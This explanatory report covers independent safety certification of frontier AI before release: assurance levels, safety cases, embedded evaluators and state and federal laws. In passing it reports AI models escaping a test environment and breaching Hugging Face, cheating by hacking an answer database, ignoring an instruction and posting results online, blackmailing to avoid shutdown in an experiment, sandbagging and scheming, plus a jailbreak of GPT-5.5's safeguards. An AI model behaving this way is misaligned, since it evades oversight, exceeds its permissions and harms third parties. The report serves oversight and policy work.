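# Independent safety certification of AI systems before release, and when the parties accept it

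## What certification before release means

In independent safety certification, an outside body states that a named AI system meets a stated safety standard, and others may rely on that statement. When certification comes before release, the developer (the company that builds the system) waits for the statement before offering the system to customers or the public. Makers of aircraft and medicines have long worked under similar rules. As of December 2026, outside assessment of the most capable AI systems is growing fast, but most of it is voluntary and much of it ends without a certificate. Outside assessors test a system or read the developer's evidence and publish what they are allowed to, but the developer decides whether to release the system.

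The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 led to something close to a dispute that a certifier would have to settle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to offer a version to the public, relying on safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round such safeguards for all types of dangerous request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model.

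AISI had reported a finding about the safeguards, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for anything more. Suppose instead that AISI had been required to say publicly whether the model was ready for release, and had answered "not ready" because it had a working jailbreak and no proper test of the fix. OpenAI, with a finished model and favourable results of its own, could fairly have objected that the verdict described a version it had already fixed. Both sides could have been honest and competent and still have disagreed. To settle the matter, they would have needed to agree beforehand on what counts as ready and who makes the final decision.

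### The thing under examination

GPT-5.5 is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest any developer has reached. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. Deployment is the use of a model, either by the developer's own staff and systems (internal deployment) or by people outside the organization (public deployment).

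A certifier has to name the version of the model it vouches for and the safeguards around it, since customers will use only that version. A developer's own checks can cover several versions. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic checked whether that model had deliberately underperformed in tests for dangerous capabilities, it sampled 1,000 test transcripts, some from the final version and some from two partly trained ones. That is a sensible way to study a model as it develops.

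Certification before release can also come too late, because a developer may already be using the model internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training Anthropic completed between July and October 2026, and staff were already using such models for their research. In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In the summer, models under test at OpenAI had broken out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. A release gate, a rule that forbids release without a favourable verdict, would not have prevented that breach if it covered only public deployment.

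### Certification and its neighbours

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people who work on AI oversight often treat auditing, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), evaluation and assurance as the same thing. It warned that the words may lose their meaning. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, defines certification more precisely. After an independent evaluation, an independent body must state that the system has met criteria fixed in advance.

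An evaluation is a test or study of what a system does, and it need not require anyone to act on its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, reviewed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and tied to the finding. Some companies may have acted quietly, which this method cannot detect, but outsiders could not tell from the public record whether most of the warnings had changed anything.

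An audit examines a developer's claims, systems and practices against criteria, using evidence the public cannot see. The auditor may then issue a certificate, or an opinion without certification. In a self-assessment, the developer judges itself. OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* shows that the bar was OpenAI's own. The decision counts in the company's favour, since it gave up a release, but it does not help outsiders judge the models that OpenAI has passed.

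Where a government requires a licence, releasing an AI system without one is unlawful. NTIA treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It also considered a voluntary scheme, which it thought could guide buyers and lead companies to compete on trustworthiness if it was rigorous and independent enough. Several organisations that commented to NTIA wanted more than voluntary certification for the most capable models. OpenAI supported licensing future generations of them, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, proposed certification before release that would cover information security, safety culture and technical safety. The security firm Trail of Bits objected that any definition of AI broad enough for a general licensing scheme would include ordinary software. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, predicted a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Another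 commenter pointed out that a licensing rule could delay corrections to products already in use. NTIA concluded that certifying every AI system would be impractical and that the benefit of proof before release had to be weighed against ease of entry to the market.

That leaves room for a licence that covers only a few very capable models. The argument about small competitors is weakest for these models because they already cost so much to train. In an account reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he argued publicly in June 2026 for giving government the power to block releases.

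In the same month, the US government restricted two AI models without a certification process. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company believed the order was prompted by a jailbreak of Fable 5, but said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Before launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, but no one had judged the results against a standard that both Anthropic and the government accepted. A developer may therefore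 want a certificate for its own protection.

### The parties

Certification involves at least three parties, and a contested one brings in more. A single organisation can hold several of these positions at once.

| Party | What it can gain | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the system and wants to release it | A statement that customers and officials may believe more readily than its own | Time, some secrecy and, after a refusal, the release |
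| Certifier: examines the system and issues or refuses the certificate | Influence, a reputation for sound judgement, often fees | That reputation, if a certified system does harm; future work, if developers can choose someone more lenient |
| Relying party: a regulator, customer, insurer, rival or member of the public who acts on the certificate | A basis for action without seeing the evidence | Safety or money if the certificate is wrong; a useful product if the refusal is wrong |
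| Contesting parties: disagree about the release and have something to lose by the verdict | An end to the dispute that does not depend on who is stronger | The point in dispute |
| Incumbent: already has the power to act and loses by an adverse verdict | Less opposition, if the verdict is favourable | Freedom to go ahead when it chooses |

A developer with a finished model usually benefits from the status quo, because without a release gate it can release the model. It therefore has the least need for the certifier's decision. A government that backs the developer may be in the same position. The developer's rivals may welcome a refusal for reasons unrelated to safety, so the parties care about the decision for different reasons.

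### Three products against the definition

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the risks it found. It can be long and candid, and it can include results from outside testers. But the developer writes it, so even a scrupulous system card is a self-assessment and does not meet the definition of certification, which requires an outside body. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, according to his own statement in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He resigned in the autumn of 2026, convinced that the AI companies were not being careful enough.

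METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* comes closer. METR is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR read the argument and additional material that Anthropic had not made public, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR reached an independent and unwelcome judgement, but it was judging a written argument. A weak argument can have a true conclusion, so the finding did not mean that the model was dangerous or had failed a standard for release. Anthropic had already released the model when METR published the review in May 2026, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct the problem by revising its public report.

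Such a review can draw on the reviewer's own tests. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, though it had not gathered them for the review. A certifier would have less freedom to choose its tests, because it would have to run the ones the standard required.

Certificates in the strict sense do exist in the commercial market. On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and sells assessments against them, launched three AI schemes, set out in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. They differ in what the customer receives:

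- For a specific AI product, BSI assesses how well the company identifies and controls risks, using the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. A successful company receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to a "Mark of Trust".
- For applications built on large language models, such as chatbots, BSI tests correctness, factual consistency, toxicity and the like. The customer receives an independent evaluation, with strengths and weaknesses, and no certificate.
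- For high-risk biometric systems, such as remote identification of people, BSI follows the procedure in the EU's AI Act, under which a positive assessment ends in a certificate. BSI does not yet have the official designation it needs to issue one with legal effect, so for now the service only prepares companies for the formal assessment.

BSI also certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages its AI work. This certificate covers only the management system, so a company can hold one and still build a model that fails a safety test. The product-level certificate applies to a named product, but it certifies how risk is handled and may not show how much risk remains. Neither certificate would have established whether the safeguards on the version of GPT-5.5 going to the public were strong enough.

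### Why anyone wants it, and the main objection

The argument for certification starts from the fact that outsiders cannot see the internal data they would need to check a developer's public report. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its researchers. It compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other data, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's AI development, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

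Publishing everything would not be a good remedy. Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's report before publication, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his defence in full. The defence serves the company's interests, but it has some merit, since instructions for a working jailbreak or a dangerous biological experiment plainly should not appear in a public safety report. If some of the evidence has to stay secret, and the developer should not be the sole judge of its own work, somebody else has to examine the evidence and tell everyone else what they may conclude. One way to do this is to have outside evaluators work inside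 the company with access close to that of its staff.

The main objection is that a weak certificate may be worse than none, because people stop asking questions once they see it. The limits of current testing give this objection some force. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government left certification of AI products out of scope. It cautioned that certificates for the methods of assurance firms may imply a consensus that does not exist and are slow to change as practice improves. It also cited a survey in which certification of cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average. By comparison, three Anthropic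 models finished training within about four months.

Demand for certificates does not answer the objection. BSI, which sells validation of AI tools, cites research in which 67 percent of business leaders would trust such tools more if an external organisation had validated them. The figure measures willingness to trust, and the same willingness would lead people to rely on a poor certificate.

Defenders of certification reply that a certifier can state what it examined and how sure it is. Bogen asks assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined, and to set the threshold for concern before they run the test. A January 2026 proposal for AI Assurance Levels would grade how much confidence an audit provides. From such a statement, a regulator or insurer can see that a certificate covers only, say, cyber misuse of one version. This answers the objection for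 readers who study the terms, but does much less for a customer who sees only a mark on a product page. It also cannot help with a hazard that nobody thought to write into the standard. Bogen warns against pursuing specific tests at the expense of broader inquiry, because open-ended exploration finds harms that no one has yet defined.

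## What a safety certificate can claim

A certifier cannot test the claim "this system is safe" without first settling what the system consists of, which harm is at issue, how people will use it, what counts as passing, and how sure anyone can be of the answer. A claim that one system is safer than another can also mean less than it seems to. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic admits that by calling a new model safer than the last one, it means only that the new model did better on tests that somebody designed.

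### From a vague sentence to a certificate

Suppose a developer wants to tell customers that its chat product, Lark 2, is safe. The certifier first has to decide whether "Lark 2" means the model's weights, the product customers use (the weights plus filters, instructions and account checks), or the whole company, including its servers, staff and other models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against examining one of these and drawing conclusions about another, which they call an abstraction error. An auditor may see only the best-behaved of a company's many models. The same weights may behave differently after the company switches on a new tool or loosens a filter. Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together. A company with a well-defended product may also keep the weights on poorly defended servers, where a thief can copy them and run them without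 safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore audit the whole company. That is a lot to require for a certificate on one release, and widening the audit also makes the result less exact. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents (AI systems that act with some autonomy) adds sources of variation. A result at one level also does not reliably predict the result at the next. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites a METR trial in which AI agents unexpectedly slowed software development. Lark's certifier chooses to certify the product, because customers will use it.

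A certificate also needs to specify which harm it covers. Brundage and colleagues group the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. No single test covers them all. Lark's certifier picks one form of misuse: helping someone without professional training break into a company's network.

The conditions of use matter because people rarely stop at one question. Ryan reports that Anthropic advises testing long conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may give in by the fifth. The certifier allows conversations of up to 50 messages, with web search on and code execution off. The threshold needs as much care, because a standard that only rewarded refusals would pass a product that refused everything. Anthropic points out that a flat refusal to someone in a suicidal crisis is itself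 a failure. Lark's standard counts how many harmful requests attackers can get answered and, separately, how many harmless requests Lark refuses.

That leaves confidence, which depends partly on how hard the certifier tried. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so a certificate based on three hours of attacks would have meant little. Lark's certifier allows 200. The finished text might read:

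> We examined the public chat version of Lark 2, with the checkpoint and safeguard settings listed in the annex. The standard requires safeguards that stop a person without professional training from getting help to break into a company's network. Ten specialists attacked the safeguards for a total of 200 hours, in conversations of up to 50 messages, with web search on and code execution off. Lark fails if any technique draws usable answers to more than 5 of the standard's 100 harmful requests, or if Lark refuses more than 10 of the standard's 100 harmless security questions. The most successful technique drew usable answers to 2 harmful requests, and Lark refused 4 harmless questions, so it meets the standard. We relied on the developer's statement that customers will receive the settings we tested. We did not examine versions in internal use, the security of the weights or any other kind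 of harm. We provide limited assurance. This certificate lapses if the developer changes the model, its safeguards or its tools.

The figures are invented, but the form follows Brundage and colleagues, who ask that each certification name the model version, the safety configuration and the route to the user, and define which changes require a new examination. The certifier can establish that the best technique produced two answers, but no test can determine whether five would have been acceptable, because that is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

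Such a certificate usually rests on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Lark's would go roughly as follows. The 100 requests resemble what a real intruder would ask. The specialists were at least as skilled as the people the safeguards have to stop. Customers will get the settings that the specialists attacked. So the safeguards will keep this kind of help from untrained people. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how an outside reviewer checks a safety case for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research in this way. A safety case also helps when a developer disputes a refusal, because the developer has to say which step the certifier got wrong, and the two sides can argue about, say, whether the specialists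 were skilled enough.

### Three kinds of claim

Lark's certificate concerns safeguards. A developer might instead claim that its system lacks the dangerous ability, or that the company followed its own safety policy. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true even if the system later causes harm.

The Frontier Model Forum's example of a claim of inability is that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". To support it, assessors have to switch the safeguards off, because a filter that blocks an answer also hides whether the model could have given a correct one. They have to use the best available methods of eliciting the model's abilities and look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. They also have to check that they are measuring the right thing. A model may answer microbiology questions well and still be no help with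 a weapon, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles. Even a sound result covers only the users and harms tested. If the claim is about novices, an expert may still make good use of the model's partial help, and a model that is useless for biological weapons may be very good at fraud.

A claim that a model's safeguards hold needs results from tests both with and without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should run both. Testing without the safeguards shows how much harm could follow if they failed, and testing with them shows how likely they are to fail. If a company runs only one set of tests, a model that is merely weak may appear well guarded, and the company may then put the same untested safeguards on a much more capable successor.

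Harm can also come from systems the safeguards do not cover. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face included versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A certificate for the public version's safeguards could still have been accurate on the day of the breach.

The third claim is that the developer followed its own policy. An auditor reads release checklists, records of decisions and the log of concerns that staff raised, then interviews people to find out whether the company works as its documents describe. This claim may be the easiest of the three to verify, but it is the least informative about danger because the developer wrote the policy. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of leading companies with their own list of risks and found that the policies covered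 information security fully, but misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms only in part. A company could follow such a policy completely and still release a chatbot on which some users become dangerously dependent.

Developers of the most capable models will increasingly have to rely on safeguards. Under the procedure the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks that ability, and must show instead that its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. That claim is harder to certify, because one clever attacker can disprove it soon after the certificate is issued.

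### AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a product with very different grounds for confidence if, for example, one spent three weeks sending it questions and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could report with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

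| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
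| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including weights and training data; internal communications about safety | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and facilities at short notice | No one has an evasion technique unknown to well-resourced experts |

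The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues give "with very high uncertainty".

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system and can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps in the documents. The auditor can miss abilities that take more skill to draw out and cannot rule out deliberate concealment of any kind. Lark's certificate would be at this level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best current practice and counted an early METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples.

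At AAL-2, the auditor relies less on the company's statements and more on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model it is examining is the one in use, and asks staff in several departments how decisions are really made. This can expose carelessness and selective use of favourable results. It can still miss a secret training run, a sophisticated fraud or a problem in an area the auditor did not sample. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and thought it could be ready by mid-2026.

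At AAL-3, auditors can examine everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude it. They follow training runs and release decisions as they happen. They also use compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its processors. If a large amount of processor time is missing from the accounts, the company may have trained a model it did not disclose. AAL-3 would catch most concealment and corner-cutting, but it would not satisfy a party that expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat, at least when the stakes are very high.

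At AAL-4, the auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to deceive them. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the same facts. They inspect buildings without warning, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level.

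Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible as things stood in January 2026. Compute accounting is technically hard. Both levels also require training records that the company cannot forge, and AAL-4 requires chips that can prove what they have been running. Secure computing environments that hide the developer's secrets from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer had worked only on small systems outside commercial use. The necessary institutions were also missing. Both levels depend on accredited auditors, and AAL-3 also depends on a body that can inspect the audit itself and on someone other than the company paying for the audit. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

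The two assurance levels within reach both assume that the developer is not deliberately deceiving the auditor. This limits their use in a contested release, where a rival or hostile government may suspect such deception. An AAL-2 certificate can settle a dispute about whether the developer was careless, but it does little to reassure someone who thinks the developer is lying.

### Whether certification comes too early

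Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors have much to certify yet in her essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works with METR but wrote it in her own name. The essay is about loss of control, the danger that AI systems might undermine or escape human authority.

Cotra's first premise is that developers do not make structured, standard claims about this risk. Their published statements are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions. Her second premise is that nobody has a settled method of measuring the risk. Companies report how their models score on tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend), but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI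 systems might suddenly begin to improve themselves much faster. An auditor needs a definite claim and a way to test it, so Cotra argues that verification is premature if both are missing.

She wants common safety standards to be enforced across the whole industry eventually. But she thinks outside investigators should first produce far more evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Companies could then copy safety methods that work elsewhere, independent scientists could join the discussion, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent.

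Her second premise has support from professional AI testers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a July 2025 paper in which AISI criticised tests of whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, models threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair to stop him from shutting them down, but the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. Such an experiment can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

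The first premise is easier to answer. If developers make no claims precise enough to test, an auditor can insist on some. Within a week of Cotra's essay, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published a design for outside assessment built around confirming or refuting developers' claims, in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to defeat the controls on itself or its successors:

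- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning that pointed to subversion would come to light.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months on these questions. OpenAI's description of the project, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, commits Apollo to assessing all four claims.

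These claims are not equally easy to test. The claim about internal use concerns past events, and a single attempt in the logs would refute it. If Apollo finds none, readers still have to trust that the logs are complete and that someone would recognise a subtle attempt. Apollo can examine the claim about training by reading the data, but it will have to decide how much reward for bad behaviour is too much. Cotra's second premise is a problem for the claim about tests, since nobody agrees on what makes a test of this kind strong. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) says it is unclear how to test for scheming correctly "even with perfect access".

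So the reply succeeds against the first premise but only partly against the second. A certifier could honestly state that it had searched a given set of logs and found no attempt at subversion. It could not yet state that the risk of losing control is acceptably low, even with four favourable answers. Cotra's wish for open evidence is also only partly met, because OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. Her objection is weaker against a certificate like Lark's, which concerns a misuse that testers can attempt themselves. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that the lack of technical standards for testing capabilities makes assessors' results hard to compare.

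### Whether it comes too late

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. In that breach, models being tested on their hacking abilities cheated by breaking into a database that held the answers. According to Transformer, OpenAI had disclosed another incident the day before, in which an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for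 harm".

Internal models can do damage in less obvious ways. They write much of the code developers use to build the next model, and a badly misaligned one might sabotage that work or pass its goals on to its successor. They may also have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often deployed no internal safeguards. Much of the risk therefore depends on how a company monitors and controls its models, which a test of the final version does not examine.

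Late testing may also miss evidence that existed earlier. Suppose that halfway through training, a model's written reasoning shows that it behaves well only to avoid correction. The developer notices and trains the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning, and the alarming passages disappear. The model may have lost the goal of avoiding correction, or it may only have stopped writing about it, and someone who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell which. The problem gets worse if the model can recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive system with this ability could look harmless during testing and behave differently afterwards.

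Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and review how the developer responded whenever something went wrong. Much of this could happen during training, so it need not delay the release as a final examination does. Apollo is not sure that scheming is easier to detect during training, and it says that no one has yet seen a true schemer outside the laboratory. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But OpenAI's incidents have already happened, so the case for examining internal use does not depend on future schemers.

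A final examination still has value. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called testing at this stage insufficient but probably necessary, because it can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime. Lark's certificate concerns a harm of that sort, so just before public release is a reasonable time to issue it.

The term "pre-deployment" is misleading, because a certificate issued just before public release comes in time for customers but too late for staff who already use the model and for bystanders such as Hugging Face. A certifier should therefore name the deployment it means. Apollo Research has called for evaluations and safety cases before internal deployment. UK AISI suggests testing at intervals, for example when a model in training outperforms the previous best model and again after major changes to a released system.

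*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the most concrete rule. A developer would have to send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime, and the auditor could permit earlier use in an emergency.

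Such a rule would give a certifier time to act before staff depend on a model. It would not have stopped the breach at Hugging Face, because those models were being tested and the rule exempts safety testing. A certifier cannot judge a model's behaviour before its first use, because examining a model requires running it. Before then, the certifier could vouch only for the containment: whether the test environment is sealed, who is watching, and how quickly they can shut the model down.

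## The certifier's mandate

A certifier that finds a leaky test environment, or safeguards that are too weak, can do only what its mandate allows. The mandate sets out the certifier's authority: who grants it, which systems it covers, whether the developer must submit to an examination, what happens after a refusal, and who hears an appeal. A law can have strict rules about which developers must be examined and still leave them free to ignore the result.

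### What a refusal can do

If the specialists had found a technique that got Lark 2 to give usable answers to 9 of the 100 harmful requests, Lark 2 would have failed, because the standard allows only 5.

If the certifier's mandate is to give the developer an advisory opinion, the developer may release the system the same afternoon, even if the opinion is unfavorable. A duty to publish the opinion adds pressure from customers and insurers, but the developer still decides whether to release. A law can also attach a legal benefit to the certificate. The developer could then sell the system without a certificate, but would be in a weaker position if somebody used the system to break into a company and the company sued. Only a release gate, which makes certification a condition of release, keeps the system off the market until it passes.

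California came close to giving developers of certified AI models an advantage in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the bill's successive drafts. Under the first, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Such a rule gives developers a strong reason to seek a certificate without forcing them to, but it also shifts part of the loss from a carelessly issued certificate onto the victim. Legislators dropped the rule, and under the version they passed, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

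A gate also differs from a power to stop a release in what happens when officials do nothing. Under a gate, Lark stays off the market, but under a stopping power it goes out unless an official acts in time and has the evidence to justify it. So if nobody yet knows whether the safeguards hold, Lark is released under a stopping power but not under a gate.

### Laws and proposals as of December 2026

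California's two new laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the people who audit AI. SB 813, printed in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Nobody has to hire one to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria is not an endorsement of any system. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft would have created a state commission and recognised assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance.

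The companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, no unregistered person may sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California will therefore regulate certifiers before it requires anyone to be certified. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that she expects audit requirements to follow and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Governor Gavin Newsom has also assembled a group of experts, who were due to report in November 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, their task is to recommend whether evaluators must work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

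Illinois's SB 315 already requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on the wording. Because the audits are annual, a developer could release a model a month after one audit and sell it for eleven months before the next. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and a bill could follow early in 2027.

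The federal schemes already in operation depend on the companies' consent. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers may decline to take part. The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Its signatories promised to set up internal controls and have outsiders assess them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter definitions, but the gap still matters to relying parties.

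The most detailed mandate is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license private verifiers. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier would assess the company continuously and report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate. The duty extends to internal use, so it would cover unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

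After each report the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another 7 to judge whether that was enough. A developer that refused access or failed to respond could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill lets later regulations determine when corrective action becomes compulsory. It does not require a favourable report before release. A developer could publish its own account of a model's risks and release the model on the same day, and the verifier might find a flaw months later.

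The bill's standard would also be hard to apply. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways, such as by helping with a weapon. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, so the verifier has to estimate the benefits too. A specialist in hacking or biology has no special knowledge of how much a model will do for medicine or the economy, and a developer whose safeguards were rejected could always reply that the verifier had undervalued its product. Lark's limit of 5 answers in 100 would leave less room for dispute, though it may be arbitrary.

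In September, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was still calling for a committee vote on the bill, and at the end of October the Transparency Coalition still described federal law as being in the future.

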